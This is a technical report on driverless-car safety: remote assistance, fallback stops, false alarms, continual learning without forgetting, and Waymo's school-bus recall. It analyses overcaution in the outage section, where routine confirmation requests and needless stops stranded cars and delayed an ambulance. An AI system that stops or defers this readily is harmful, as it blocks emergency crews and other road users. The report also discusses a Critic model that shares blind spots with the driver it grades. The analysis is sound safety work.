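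Remote advice requires a working connection. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, lists average delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. It cites research indicating that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

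A car at 35 mph travels about 4 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. That matters if someone is steering remotely, which Tesla told the senator's office its staff can do at up to 10 mph. When a stationary car needs a question answered, the delay is small compared with the seconds a person takes to understand the picture or the minutes the request may spend in a queue. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how close any of them is to capacity.

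A person asked for help can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

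All seven companies told the senator's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows why that is hard to guarantee. A car requests help because its own perception has not settled the question, so it may have no independent basis for rejecting the answer. In the report, the senator asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, since about half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad. But the NTSB places this agent in Novi, Michigan, so working overseas does not explain the mistake. A safer design might keep the car stopped unless the advice agreed with a second check by its own sensors, though this would make some waits longer.

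### When a whole fleet needs help

Remote assistance depends on requests being spread out. If 3,000 cars each send one request every two hours and each request takes a minute to answer, an average of 25 staff are busy at any moment, and 70 are plenty. But if 1,000 cars send a request at the same time, 70 people need more than 14 minutes to answer them all. These request rates are invented, but simultaneous requests would cause longer waits than independent ones whatever the rate.

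On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Many requests came at once, the backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, and paused the service.

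*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the December power outage. That figure probably counts some cars more than once, because *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes Waymo's data as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

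The surge also delayed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which made the failure worse because the people trying to clear the streets could not get through promptly either. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

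The cars had detected an unusual condition, and their default rule for it was correct. The harm came from the confirmation requests, which Waymo says it introduced "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and which had worked in smaller outages. A request makes sense when

(p − q) × F > c × w

where p is the chance that the car would make a serious mistake without advice, q is the chance that it would make one with advice, F is the harm from the mistake, c is the harm per minute of standing in the road, and w is the expected wait. If the wait grows from 10 seconds to 15 minutes, the right-hand side grows 90-fold. A request that was sensible on a normal evening can then do more harm than good. The car should cross unaided if it can do so safely and otherwise get out of the lane, but to choose correctly it needs an estimate of the wait.

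Waymo's fix gives the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This lowers p and the number of requests, but it covers only outages, and an earthquake or a sudden flood could cause another spike in requests. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had introduced a triage system for operational problems, which would help whatever the cause of the spike.

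Soon after the outage, Smith had already suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor queueing and triage could make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A's request doesn't help until B moves, so staff who answer requests in order of arrival can waste much of their time. A dispatcher would need to see which car is holding up the rest, but a system that treats each car separately doesn't show this.

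### Handover to a person in the car

The standard fallback at Level 3 is handover to the person in the driving seat, who needs no data connection and can use the controls at once. That person must be licensed and attentive, and must have enough warning to understand the scene. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels 120 metres during a four-second warning. That may be enough time to brake for an obvious obstacle but too little to work out which of several lanes is closed.

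Handover is most dangerous when the warning comes late, because the person then takes control at the hardest moment of the trip. The Uber crash in Tempe showed how badly this can go when the operator is looking elsewhere. A Level 3 vehicle also needs a plan for when nobody responds. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators must define the role of this "fallback user" clearly and consistently.

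A robotaxi passenger cannot take over the driving. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Slade, whose Waymo car drove down a freeway construction lane at about 70 mph. "You can't jump into the seat," Slade said, and "No one was picking up." The car later left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a company representative called. A driverless car must therefore be able to end a trip safely when neither the passenger nor the remote staff can help.

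### Coming to a stop

The last response is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often try to stop this way, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot contact remote staff in time. To do so, a car needs working steering and brakes, and enough perception to find a safe space. The office points out that this assumes the car can leave the road without help from the remote staff it could not reach.

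Where a vehicle stops matters as much as whether it stops. A human driver who comes round a bend at 30 metres per second and finds a stationary car needs at least the 105 metres calculated above to stop, and probably more, because a surprised person often takes longer than a second to react. If the bend hides the car until the driver is 60 metres away, braking alone cannot prevent a crash. On a freeway, it may be safer for a vehicle with degraded sensors to continue slowly to a shoulder or exit than to stop in its lane. In a construction zone, though, people may be working on the shoulder.

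Smith argues that SAE's definition needs a minimum requirement, so that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, does not count as having reached a minimal risk condition. If the car only pauses there while it waits for advice, Smith would arguably classify the system as Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to reach that condition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a May drafting proposal for the UN rules that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker, because a stop in a lane may mitigate a risk without making it minimal.

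Where a car should stop depends on why it is stopping, and sometimes it should stop in its lane at once. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph and struck a student, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car came to rest in its lane almost immediately, and a remote agent called 911 and later directed it to the kerb. Driving off to find a better place to stop could have hurt the student further.

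A stopped car may also need help to move again. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters report from February 2026, describes a tool that lets some US staff prompt a stopped car to move out of a travel lane at 2 mph. Waymo said that nobody had used the tool outside training, so it was not used during the December outage, when crews had to retrieve dozens of cars manually.

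A car also cannot wait indefinitely for advice. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. A car without power cannot act on advice, so a car's battery level should affect how long it waits for an answer before it leaves the road.

### Teaching a model to stop

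In a modular system, engineers can write the stopping manoeuvre as a separate program. A VLA model that outputs actions directly may need to learn it. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports robot-arm experiments on models trained with other methods not to perform a particular task. Some did not turn on a stove when they controlled the arm from the beginning, but turned it on every time they took over from another model halfway through the task. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

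Liu and colleagues took recordings of the forbidden task and replaced the action at every step with an instruction to hold still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the model on these altered recordings together with normal recordings of permitted tasks. After a takeover midway, the model completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of attempts, down from 99.7%, with no recorded drops or falls. It still succeeded in 96.9% and 93.1% of attempts on two sets of permitted tasks. When they left the permitted tasks out of training, success on those tasks fell to zero.

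Developers of driving systems should train the fallback from the middle of a manoeuvre as well as from its start. A car may become uncertain halfway through a merge or a left turn, when the safe action differs from the one a few seconds earlier. The method itself is hard to apply to driving because Liu and colleagues used it only on tasks where holding still was safe, and a car at freeway speed has no equivalent command. Developers would need examples of how to leave a manoeuvre safely on many kinds of road and in different traffic. The method also teaches the model how to stop a task that people have already forbidden, so a car would still need a separate signal to trigger the fallback.

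### False alarms and excessive caution

The less reliable an alarm is, the milder the car's response should be. The 5% false-alarm rate on one-second scenes in the earlier example might be tolerable if each alarm slowed the car slightly, but a car that stopped at every alarm would be useless.

Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, or about 1,333 miles per car. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 67 hours, or 240,000 seconds. To limit each car to one needless stop a week, the false-alarm rate per second would have to be one in 240,000, which is 12,000 times lower than 5%. Even then, the fleet would make about 430 needless stops a day. Requiring an alarm to persist before the car stops would prevent some of them but also delay the response to real hazards.

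Needless stops can cause crashes. In a report to NHTSA from Austin in June 2026, a Waymo car was slowing behind another vehicle at a red light when the light turned green. The vehicle ahead moved off, but the Waymo car stopped before the intersection, and a car behind ran into it. The report gives no reason for the Waymo car's stop.

Such cases have not made the cars more likely than human drivers to be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines*, a study on the website of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did in the same areas and years, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second reduction may be smaller because the cars sometimes brake unexpectedly, or because a car has less control over the driver behind it. The figures are good evidence that cautious driving has not increased rear-end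 crashes overall, but they do not show what would happen if cars began to stop more often on freeways.

Crash rates also leave out much of the harm that caution can cause. They would not include the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco, although the delay could have killed someone. A company that adjusted its cars only to reduce crashes would tend to make them stop too readily, since a blocked street mostly harms other people.

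Some uncertainty is better handled before cars leave the depot. In November 2026, Waymo paused rides across the Bay Area ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). A parked fleet cannot block an ambulance or overwhelm remote staff with requests. But a pause, like Waymo's interim remedy for flooding, works only for hazards that someone has forecast.

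## How can a model learn new conditions without losing old skills?

A car can stay safe in an unfamiliar condition by slowing down, requesting help or staying parked, but this leaves it no better prepared for the next encounter. To drive in that condition, it needs further training, usually on recordings of the condition. The main difficulty of this continual learning is that a network trained only on new data can lose its old skills.

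### Why new training damages old skills

A neural network does not store daylight driving in one place and night driving in another. Most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, affect its output in both. Each training step changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

Here L_new is the error on the new data, ∇L_new is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. The formula does not include the error on the old data, so the update can increase that error. Researchers call a sharp increase catastrophic forgetting.

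A toy detector scores each image patch as w₁ × edges + w₂ × brightness and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 1. At first, w₁ is 1.2 and w₂ is 0.1. A pedestrian in daylight has sharp edges (1) and no bright spots (0), so the score is 1.2 and the detector reports a pedestrian. Sunlight on a windscreen has weak edges (0.3) and high brightness (1), so the score is 0.46 and the detector reports nothing. At night, a pedestrian in a reflective jacket has the same edge and brightness values as the sunlit windscreen, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

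Training on night scenes raises w₂ to 0.8. The pedestrian in the jacket and the windscreen now both score 1.16, so the car also brakes for reflections in daylight. A larger network could use the overall darkness of the scene to tell the two apart, but night recordings contain no sunlit windscreens, so training on them doesn't teach it to do this. A network can therefore forget even when it has enough capacity for both conditions.

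### Measuring what an update loses

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the average change in the scores on earlier tasks after later training. If a(j, i) is the score on task i after training on task j, and there are T tasks, then

BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)], summed over tasks 1 to T − 1

Suppose a detector learns day scenes and then night scenes. The night training raises its accuracy at night from 30% to 50% but lowers its accuracy by day from 60% to 45%. Day is the only earlier task, so backward transfer excludes the gain at night and is 45 − 60, or −15 percentage points.

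The plain average of the two accuracies rises from 45% to 47.5%, which hides the loss. But if four-fifths of the fleet's driving is by day, the average weighted by share of driving falls from 54% to 46%.

Backward transfer can also miss losses because it compares the final score with the score just after the model learned each task, which may differ from the score of the model now on the road. If the deployed model scores 70% by day, a new round of daytime training lowers this to 60%, and training on later tasks lowers it to 45%, backward transfer for daytime driving is −15 points, although the score has fallen 25 points from the deployed model's.

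### Ways to protect old skills

Replay is the simplest remedy. The developer keeps a sample of recordings from each earlier condition and mixes them into the new training, which then minimises L_new + β × L_stored, where β sets the weight of the old examples. With a few sunlit windscreens in the mix, raising w₂ too far would increase the toy detector's loss. But the sample may not contain rare scenes. If one old recording in 5,000 shows a school bus with its stop arm out, a random sample of 500 has about a 10% chance of including one.

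Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old recordings during the new training. After the old task, the developer estimates an importance Fᵢ for each weight, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the answers. It is large if a small change in that weight would change the old predictions a lot. New training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

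where θᵢ* is the weight's old value and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skills. With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 2.5 if its importance is 10, and 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. The model therefore learns the new task mostly with weights that mattered little before. This can also block learning. If the toy detector's w₂ has a high importance because of the windscreens, it cannot rise enough to detect people at night. The formula also treats each weight separately, although weights act together.

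Distillation protects the model's outputs instead of its weights. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and runs both models on the new recordings. An extra term in the loss penalises the new model when its probabilities move away from the old model's, while the rest of the loss trains it on the labels for the new task. This method needs no old recordings, but the new ones may not exercise the old skills. For example, running the old model on night scenes doesn't reveal how it handles a sunlit windscreen. The extra term also pulls the new model towards any mistakes the old model makes on the night scenes.

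Developers can also freeze the old weights and train small added modules, often called adapters. One popular type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 16, it trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Removing the module restores the old model exactly, but while the module is active, it also changes the output in the old conditions. Separate modules for day and night avoid this, but the system then has to choose between them at dusk.

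Gradient projection removes from each update the part that would change the network's response to old inputs. Developers can combine it with adapters. As the number of protected inputs grows, the network has less capacity left to learn new conditions.

### Retraining on everything

The main alternative is to retrain the model on all the data, old and new, in random order. Every batch then mixes conditions, so the model never has a stretch of training in which it can get better at night driving by getting worse at daytime driving.

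| Method | What the developer keeps | Extra training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A sample of old recordings | Small | Rare scenes may be missing |
| EWC | Old weights and their importance | Very small | Can block new learning |
| Distillation | The old model | One more pass per example | New data may not exercise old skills |
| Added modules | The old model and the modules | Often less than full training | Needs the right module at the right time |
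| Full retraining | All recordings | Grows with the archive | Cost, storage and privacy |

If data arrives in seven equal batches, training once on each batch takes seven units of computing, while retraining on the whole archive after every batch takes 1 + 2 + … + 7, or 28. The archive also needs more storage with every batch, and a company may have to delete camera recordings after a time because they show faces, number plates and people's homes. EWC and distillation let a developer delete the recordings and keep only the model, while replay keeps a small part of the recordings.

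These savings matter less to a robotaxi company than to a university laboratory, since the company usually has its archived data and a large computing budget. It still has to test every new version, whichever method produced it. A common compromise is to fine-tune often on a mixture of old and new data and retrain from scratch less often.

### Experiments on driving models

Early driving benchmarks tested perception alone. CLAD, in use by 2023, is built from SODA10M, a dataset with 20,000 labelled images from cars in four cities. According to *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving Task* (2024), CLAD divides these images into six tasks, three days and three nights, which a model learns in turn. For the classification version, the benchmark's designers cropped single objects of six classes from the images and shrank them to 32 by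 32 pixels, according to *AR-TTA* (2023). The changes in light, weather and place are real and appear in chronological order. However, CLAD can only show that a model still recognises objects, not that it can still drive around them.

Later work moved on to prediction and planning. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied selective replay to a network that predicts the paths of other road users. The method needs no signal that conditions have changed, which suits a car that drives from one kind of traffic into another. It reduced forgetting by an average of 22.71% compared with ordinary deep-learning models, leaving more than three-quarters of it.

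*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared several ways to limit forgetting while improving an end-to-end model on hard cases. EWC protected general skills well but left 39.6% of the hard cases unsolved, the highest share of any method. One would expect this because EWC holds important weights in place. The paper's own method adds adapters and accounts for their uncertainty. It led to 41% fewer forgotten cases than retraining all the weights by reinforcement learning.

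The most informative test so far is the benchmark in *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which compares each updated model with the one already in service. The researchers started with two planners, which are networks that turn the positions of surrounding objects into a path. They trained PlanTF themselves and used the published weights for Diffusion Planner. They then updated each planner on seven groups of real driving samples from the nuPlan dataset, one group at a time, for a total of 413,939 samples.

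Replay kept 512 samples from each finished group, less than 1% of the data in total, and added 19% to the number of training examples processed. After the last group, each planner drove 56 simulated scenes of 20 seconds, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The score runs from 0 to 1. "Lost" counts scenes that the deployed planner passed and the updated one failed, and "gained" counts scenes that the deployed planner failed and the updated one passed.

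| Update | PlanTF score | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed planner) | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Replay and projection kept Diffusion Planner close to its original score, but no update made either planner measurably better. Fifty-six scenes are too few to show small changes. On a larger set of 630 scenes, Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 for the deployed version, so both updates appear to have made the planner slightly worse.

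Most of Diffusion Planner's forgetting came from training on one group, which nuPlan labels "stationary". When this group came last in the adapter run, training on it raised the average error of the planned path by more than 8 metres on the other six groups. The adapters held only 0.61% of the planner's weights, but training them on this group harmed performance on the other groups 1.75 to 2 times as much as training every weight did. Freezing the original network therefore does not by itself protect old skills.

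The order of the groups strongly affected the results. When the stationary group came first, later training largely repaired the damage, and replay's lead over plain adapters shrank from 0.510 to 0.011. A developer who tested methods in only one order could easily choose the wrong one, and nobody controls the order in which new conditions appear on the road. The damage may also depend on the training recipe, since Diffusion Planner was trained with weights averaged over recent steps, but Li and colleagues did not use this averaging.

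Backward transfer can miss changes in a planner's performance, as it did with PlanTF. Over 12 runs, PlanTF's average backward transfer was −0.007, which suggests almost no forgetting, but its final score was 0.135 below that of the deployed planner. Most of this loss had already occurred when the planner finished learning each group, so backward transfer did not count it. The near-zero average also did not reflect many changes in individual scenes. On groups it had learned earlier, the planner lost 116 passes and gained 117.

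Joint training on all seven groups recovered much of the loss. With all weights updated, PlanTF reached 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters reached 0.822 instead of 0.318. Neither scored higher than its deployed version. Forgetting therefore explains much of the loss, but not why neither planner improved. One likely reason is that training rewards a planner for imitating recorded drivers, and closer imitation does not always improve driving. Simulated driving got worse in all 12 PlanTF runs, even though the planned paths came closer to the recorded ones in six of them.

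### Forgetting in vision-language models

Fine-tuning on driving data can erode the general knowledge that makes vision-language models useful in a car. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the noteworthy objects in 1,000 rare scenes, such as ones with animals or unusual vehicles. Their "knowledge retention rate" is a model's score after driving training divided by its score before.

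Every fine-tuned driving model that could be compared with its general-purpose original scored lower. RecogDrive-8B, trained on 13 datasets, kept 74% of its ability to name such objects, although it answered traffic questions slightly better than before. Models trained on a single dataset generally did worse, and several kept less than half. Variety in the training data seems to help, but these models also differ in size and design.

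A more controlled comparison used one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and several training methods. The table gives scores out of 100 and the retention rate in percent.

| Training | Noteworthy objects | Traffic questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.7 | – |
| All weights | 23.6 | 35.4 | 64.3 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 22.3 | 64.6 |
| Several LoRA experts | 27.4 | 35.0 | 74.4 |
| Experts with learned prompts | 29.0 | 41.0 | 79.0 |

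With LoRA, the model forgot as much here as with full training and learned less. Mao and colleagues designed the best method, which freezes the base model and uses a small network to choose among modules based on the scene and the question. With this method, the model still lost a fifth of its original ability.

Part of the drop may not be forgetting, because a model trained on short answers about driving may list fewer objects even though it can still recognise them. Asking it about each object directly would help to settle this. Another language model graded the answers, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed when Mao and colleagues used different graders. The test covers only descriptions, so it does not measure how much worse the cars would drive.

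Work on robots is more hopeful. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that large pretrained models retain earlier robot skills well. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of memory, both of which matter for a car. A robot model can remember how to open a drawer after it learns to stack cups, while a driving model forgets the name of an animal that was absent from its driving training.

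### The school-bus recall

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. In recall report 25E084, published by NHTSA, Waymo traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

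The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

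In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past the extended stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but the company recognised its cause only later. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a similar case in Georgia. The fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that other such incidents had occurred.

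Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. In December, Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

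The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses. A spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations in total by mid-January.

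On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ26006, into whether Waymo's school bus software fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. It lists 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but NHTSA has kept its own total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply, which cites "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and says the company has "received no citations since March".

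The fix may have had an effect even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The update was completed eight weeks after the first known case, and the new inquiry began nearly 51 weeks after that. If the count covers the whole period and 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, even though the fleet was growing. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

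At least one later incident had a different cause. The NTSB found that in Austin on 12 January 2026, the car drove on because a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented this.

It is also unclear how much of the problem was new. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the cars had been passing buses all along without Waymo noticing or acting. Waymo's engineers were looking into increased rates, which suggests that some cases occurred before the release. Education Week (2026) gives the Atlanta schools' count of nine violations starting in May 2025, but Koopman's question can't be answered from that count without the date of each violation.

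The case is a regression, since behaviour that worked before an update failed after it. Waymo's filing describes new predictions triggering an old rule at the wrong moment. It does not show catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill through retraining. The new prediction software may well have been more accurate than the old. If so, replay or EWC might not have helped, because they preserve a network's skills but do not control how the rest of the system uses its output.

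### Checking a release

Before a release, engineers run a regression suite, a set of scenes that earlier versions handled correctly, each with a condition for passing. A school-bus scene might require the car to stay still until the stop arm folds in. After each failure on the road, engineers add the scene and variations of it. The suite tests only the behaviour that somebody thought to include. Each scene also has to run long enough to catch late failures. In the failures behind the recall, the cars had slowed or stopped before they went wrong, so a test that ended at that moment would have missed the problem.

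Engineers then compare the old and new versions case by case. If the old version passes 9,600 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,700, the total has improved by 100, but the new version may have fixed 250 failures and introduced 150 others. If ten of the new failures involve school buses, engineers should delay the release.

Random variation in training complicates this comparison. When Li and colleagues repeated the same training with different random numbers, the two resulting planners' results differed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Some losses may therefore be due to chance rather than the new data or method, though they can still endanger people in the car's path. Engineers can train the same version twice to estimate how many differences to expect from chance, and examine the dangerous ones individually.

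The test must also run the whole system and let its actions affect what happens next. Checking the August 2025 predictions against recorded traffic could have shown an improvement, because the recording would not show that the planner was about to move off. In simulation, the car would have driven past the bus. In ContinualDrive, a rule that approved any update with a smaller error on recorded paths would have let through half of the PlanTF updates, and all of those drove worse than the deployed planner in simulation. Even in simulation, detecting a small improvement takes many scenes. Li and colleagues estimate that detecting a gain of 0.05 would require 63 to 90 scenes from each group, but they had eight.

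After these checks, developers install the new version on a few cars and watch for problems before updating the rest of the fleet. Waymo released its school-bus fix in stages like this. Staged release catches common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly 2 million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had tried the August release for a week, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles, with about an 8% chance of a citation. Counting every passed bus would work better than waiting for citations, but only if engineers already know to look for passed buses.

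If a serious fault appears, the developer can return the cars to the previous version. Rollback is fast because that version has already passed its tests, but it removes every improvement in the new release, including any fixes for other dangers. When Waymo found the cause of the school-bus fault in October 2025, it instead wrote a hotfix, a small correction to the current version. It began installing the hotfix six days after deciding to release it and finished 12 days later. Until the fix reaches its cars, a company can keep them away from the hazard, as Waymo did with flooded roads and as the Austin schools had asked it to do at bus times.

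### Why cars do not learn as they drive

These checks apply to one version of the software, which is the main reason deployed cars commonly run fixed versions. If 3,067 cars each adjusted their own weights every day, the company would soon have 3,067 different, untested models. Fixed versions also make faults traceable. Waymo could define the school-bus recall by listing the cars that had run releases from 20 August up to, but not including, the 5 November release.

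A car learning on the road also lacks reliable feedback. If it passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, nothing in its sensor data marks this as a mistake. It may also learn the wrong behavior from other drivers, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. In a central facility, people can label the recording as a violation before any model learns from it.

The car could also forget old skills. After a summer in Phoenix, it would have trained for months on dry roads and could lose its skill in rain before the first storm. Its onboard computer would need spare capacity for training as well.

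Central training avoids most of these problems and lets every car benefit from what one car encounters, but it is slow. The school-bus fault was on the road for about two months before the last car received the fix. Until an update arrives, a car that meets a new condition must rely on its existing training, apart from limited kinds of adaptation that leave most of the model unchanged.

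## When should a driving system learn, and from what?

A robotaxi fleet records far more driving than its developer can label, and most of it shows nothing new, so the developer has to choose which moments to learn from. Uncertainty can guide that choice. It can also guide small changes to the model while the car is on the road. Updating the model this way is much faster than waiting for the next release but harder to keep safe.

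### The fleet loop

The learning loop starts when software flags a moment, for instance because the car braked hard or requested help, or because the models in its ensemble disagreed. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), when an alarm indicates that the scene looks unlike the training data, the vehicle switches to a simpler perception system without machine learning and records the sensor data for retraining.

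The car then uploads the flagged clips. If it drives for ten hours and flags five clips of 20 seconds each, it uploads less than 0.3% of the day's driving.

A single clip of a three-wheeled cart is too little to train on, so developers search the archive for more. Software can convert every stored clip into a list of numbers and retrieve the clips whose lists are closest to the flagged clip's. This may find hundreds of carts that the system didn't flag. But if the network produces similar lists for carts and cars, the search will mostly return cars.

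People or large models label the results, and developers can simulate more examples if there are too few. The developers then retrain and test the model.

In 2025, Waymo described its version, in which a model called the Critic reviews driving logs and flags poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the driving model on them, so that the model does not just imitate its own mistakes. The Critic checks the retrained model in simulation, and a safety review follows before release. An inner loop runs entirely in simulation, where the driving model learns from rewards and penalties. In 2026, Waymo added that feedback from riders and communities also helps find problems, and that automatic labellers sort the data.

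Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But by its 2025 account, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they may share blind spots. If that model misclassifies a type of stop sign, the Critic may approve a car that drives past it without stopping. Outside reports, such as the Austin school district's reports of cars passing its school buses, are valuable because they don't depend on the company's models.

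Simulation can supply scenes that a fleet has never encountered. Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a general simulator trained on video. The company says this lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation*, 2026). Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that some experts doubt whether such data match reality closely enough. A car trained on simulated floods could learn to rely on a kind of reflection that real water lacks.

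### Active learning

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. The idea dates back to at least 1992, when David MacKay published a paper, cited by Keller and colleagues, on choosing data by the information they would provide.

For an ensemble, the expected information from a label is the disagreement term of the entropy split. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clips, each with a total uncertainty of 1 bit, and can label only 100. In 900 of them, people hesitate at the kerb, and every ensemble member gives a 50% chance that they will step out. The other 100 show three-wheeled carts, and the members give confident but opposite answers. Ranking by total uncertainty leaves all the clips tied, and breaking the ties at random would select about ten of the cart clips. Ranking by disagreement would select all 100. Active learning should therefore seek epistemic uncertainty,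 which suitable data can reduce.

Disagreement alone is a poor basis for choosing which images to label. A 20-second clip at ten frames a second contains 200 nearly identical images, which may all score highly even though labelling a few would teach the model most of what they contain. Developers therefore also select for variety. They also need to consider how much an image matters for driving, since ensemble members may disagree about a strange advertising balloon that has no effect on it.

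Evidence that uncertainty improves data selection for driving is mixed. Manchingal and colleagues ran active learning on their road-ahead classifier, and their network overtook an ordinary one once 45% of the data was labelled. They credit uncertainty-driven sampling, but comparing two networks does not separate the effect of the sampling from that of the network. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares selection methods directly. In one set of results, uncertainty-based selection scored below random selection on seven of ten measures. On the last of these, random selection scored 89.4, uncertainty 89.0 and the best method, MOSAIC, 90.3. Random selection is a strong baseline because it at least keeps the ordinary mix of driving.

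### SAGE: learning from an expert's takeovers

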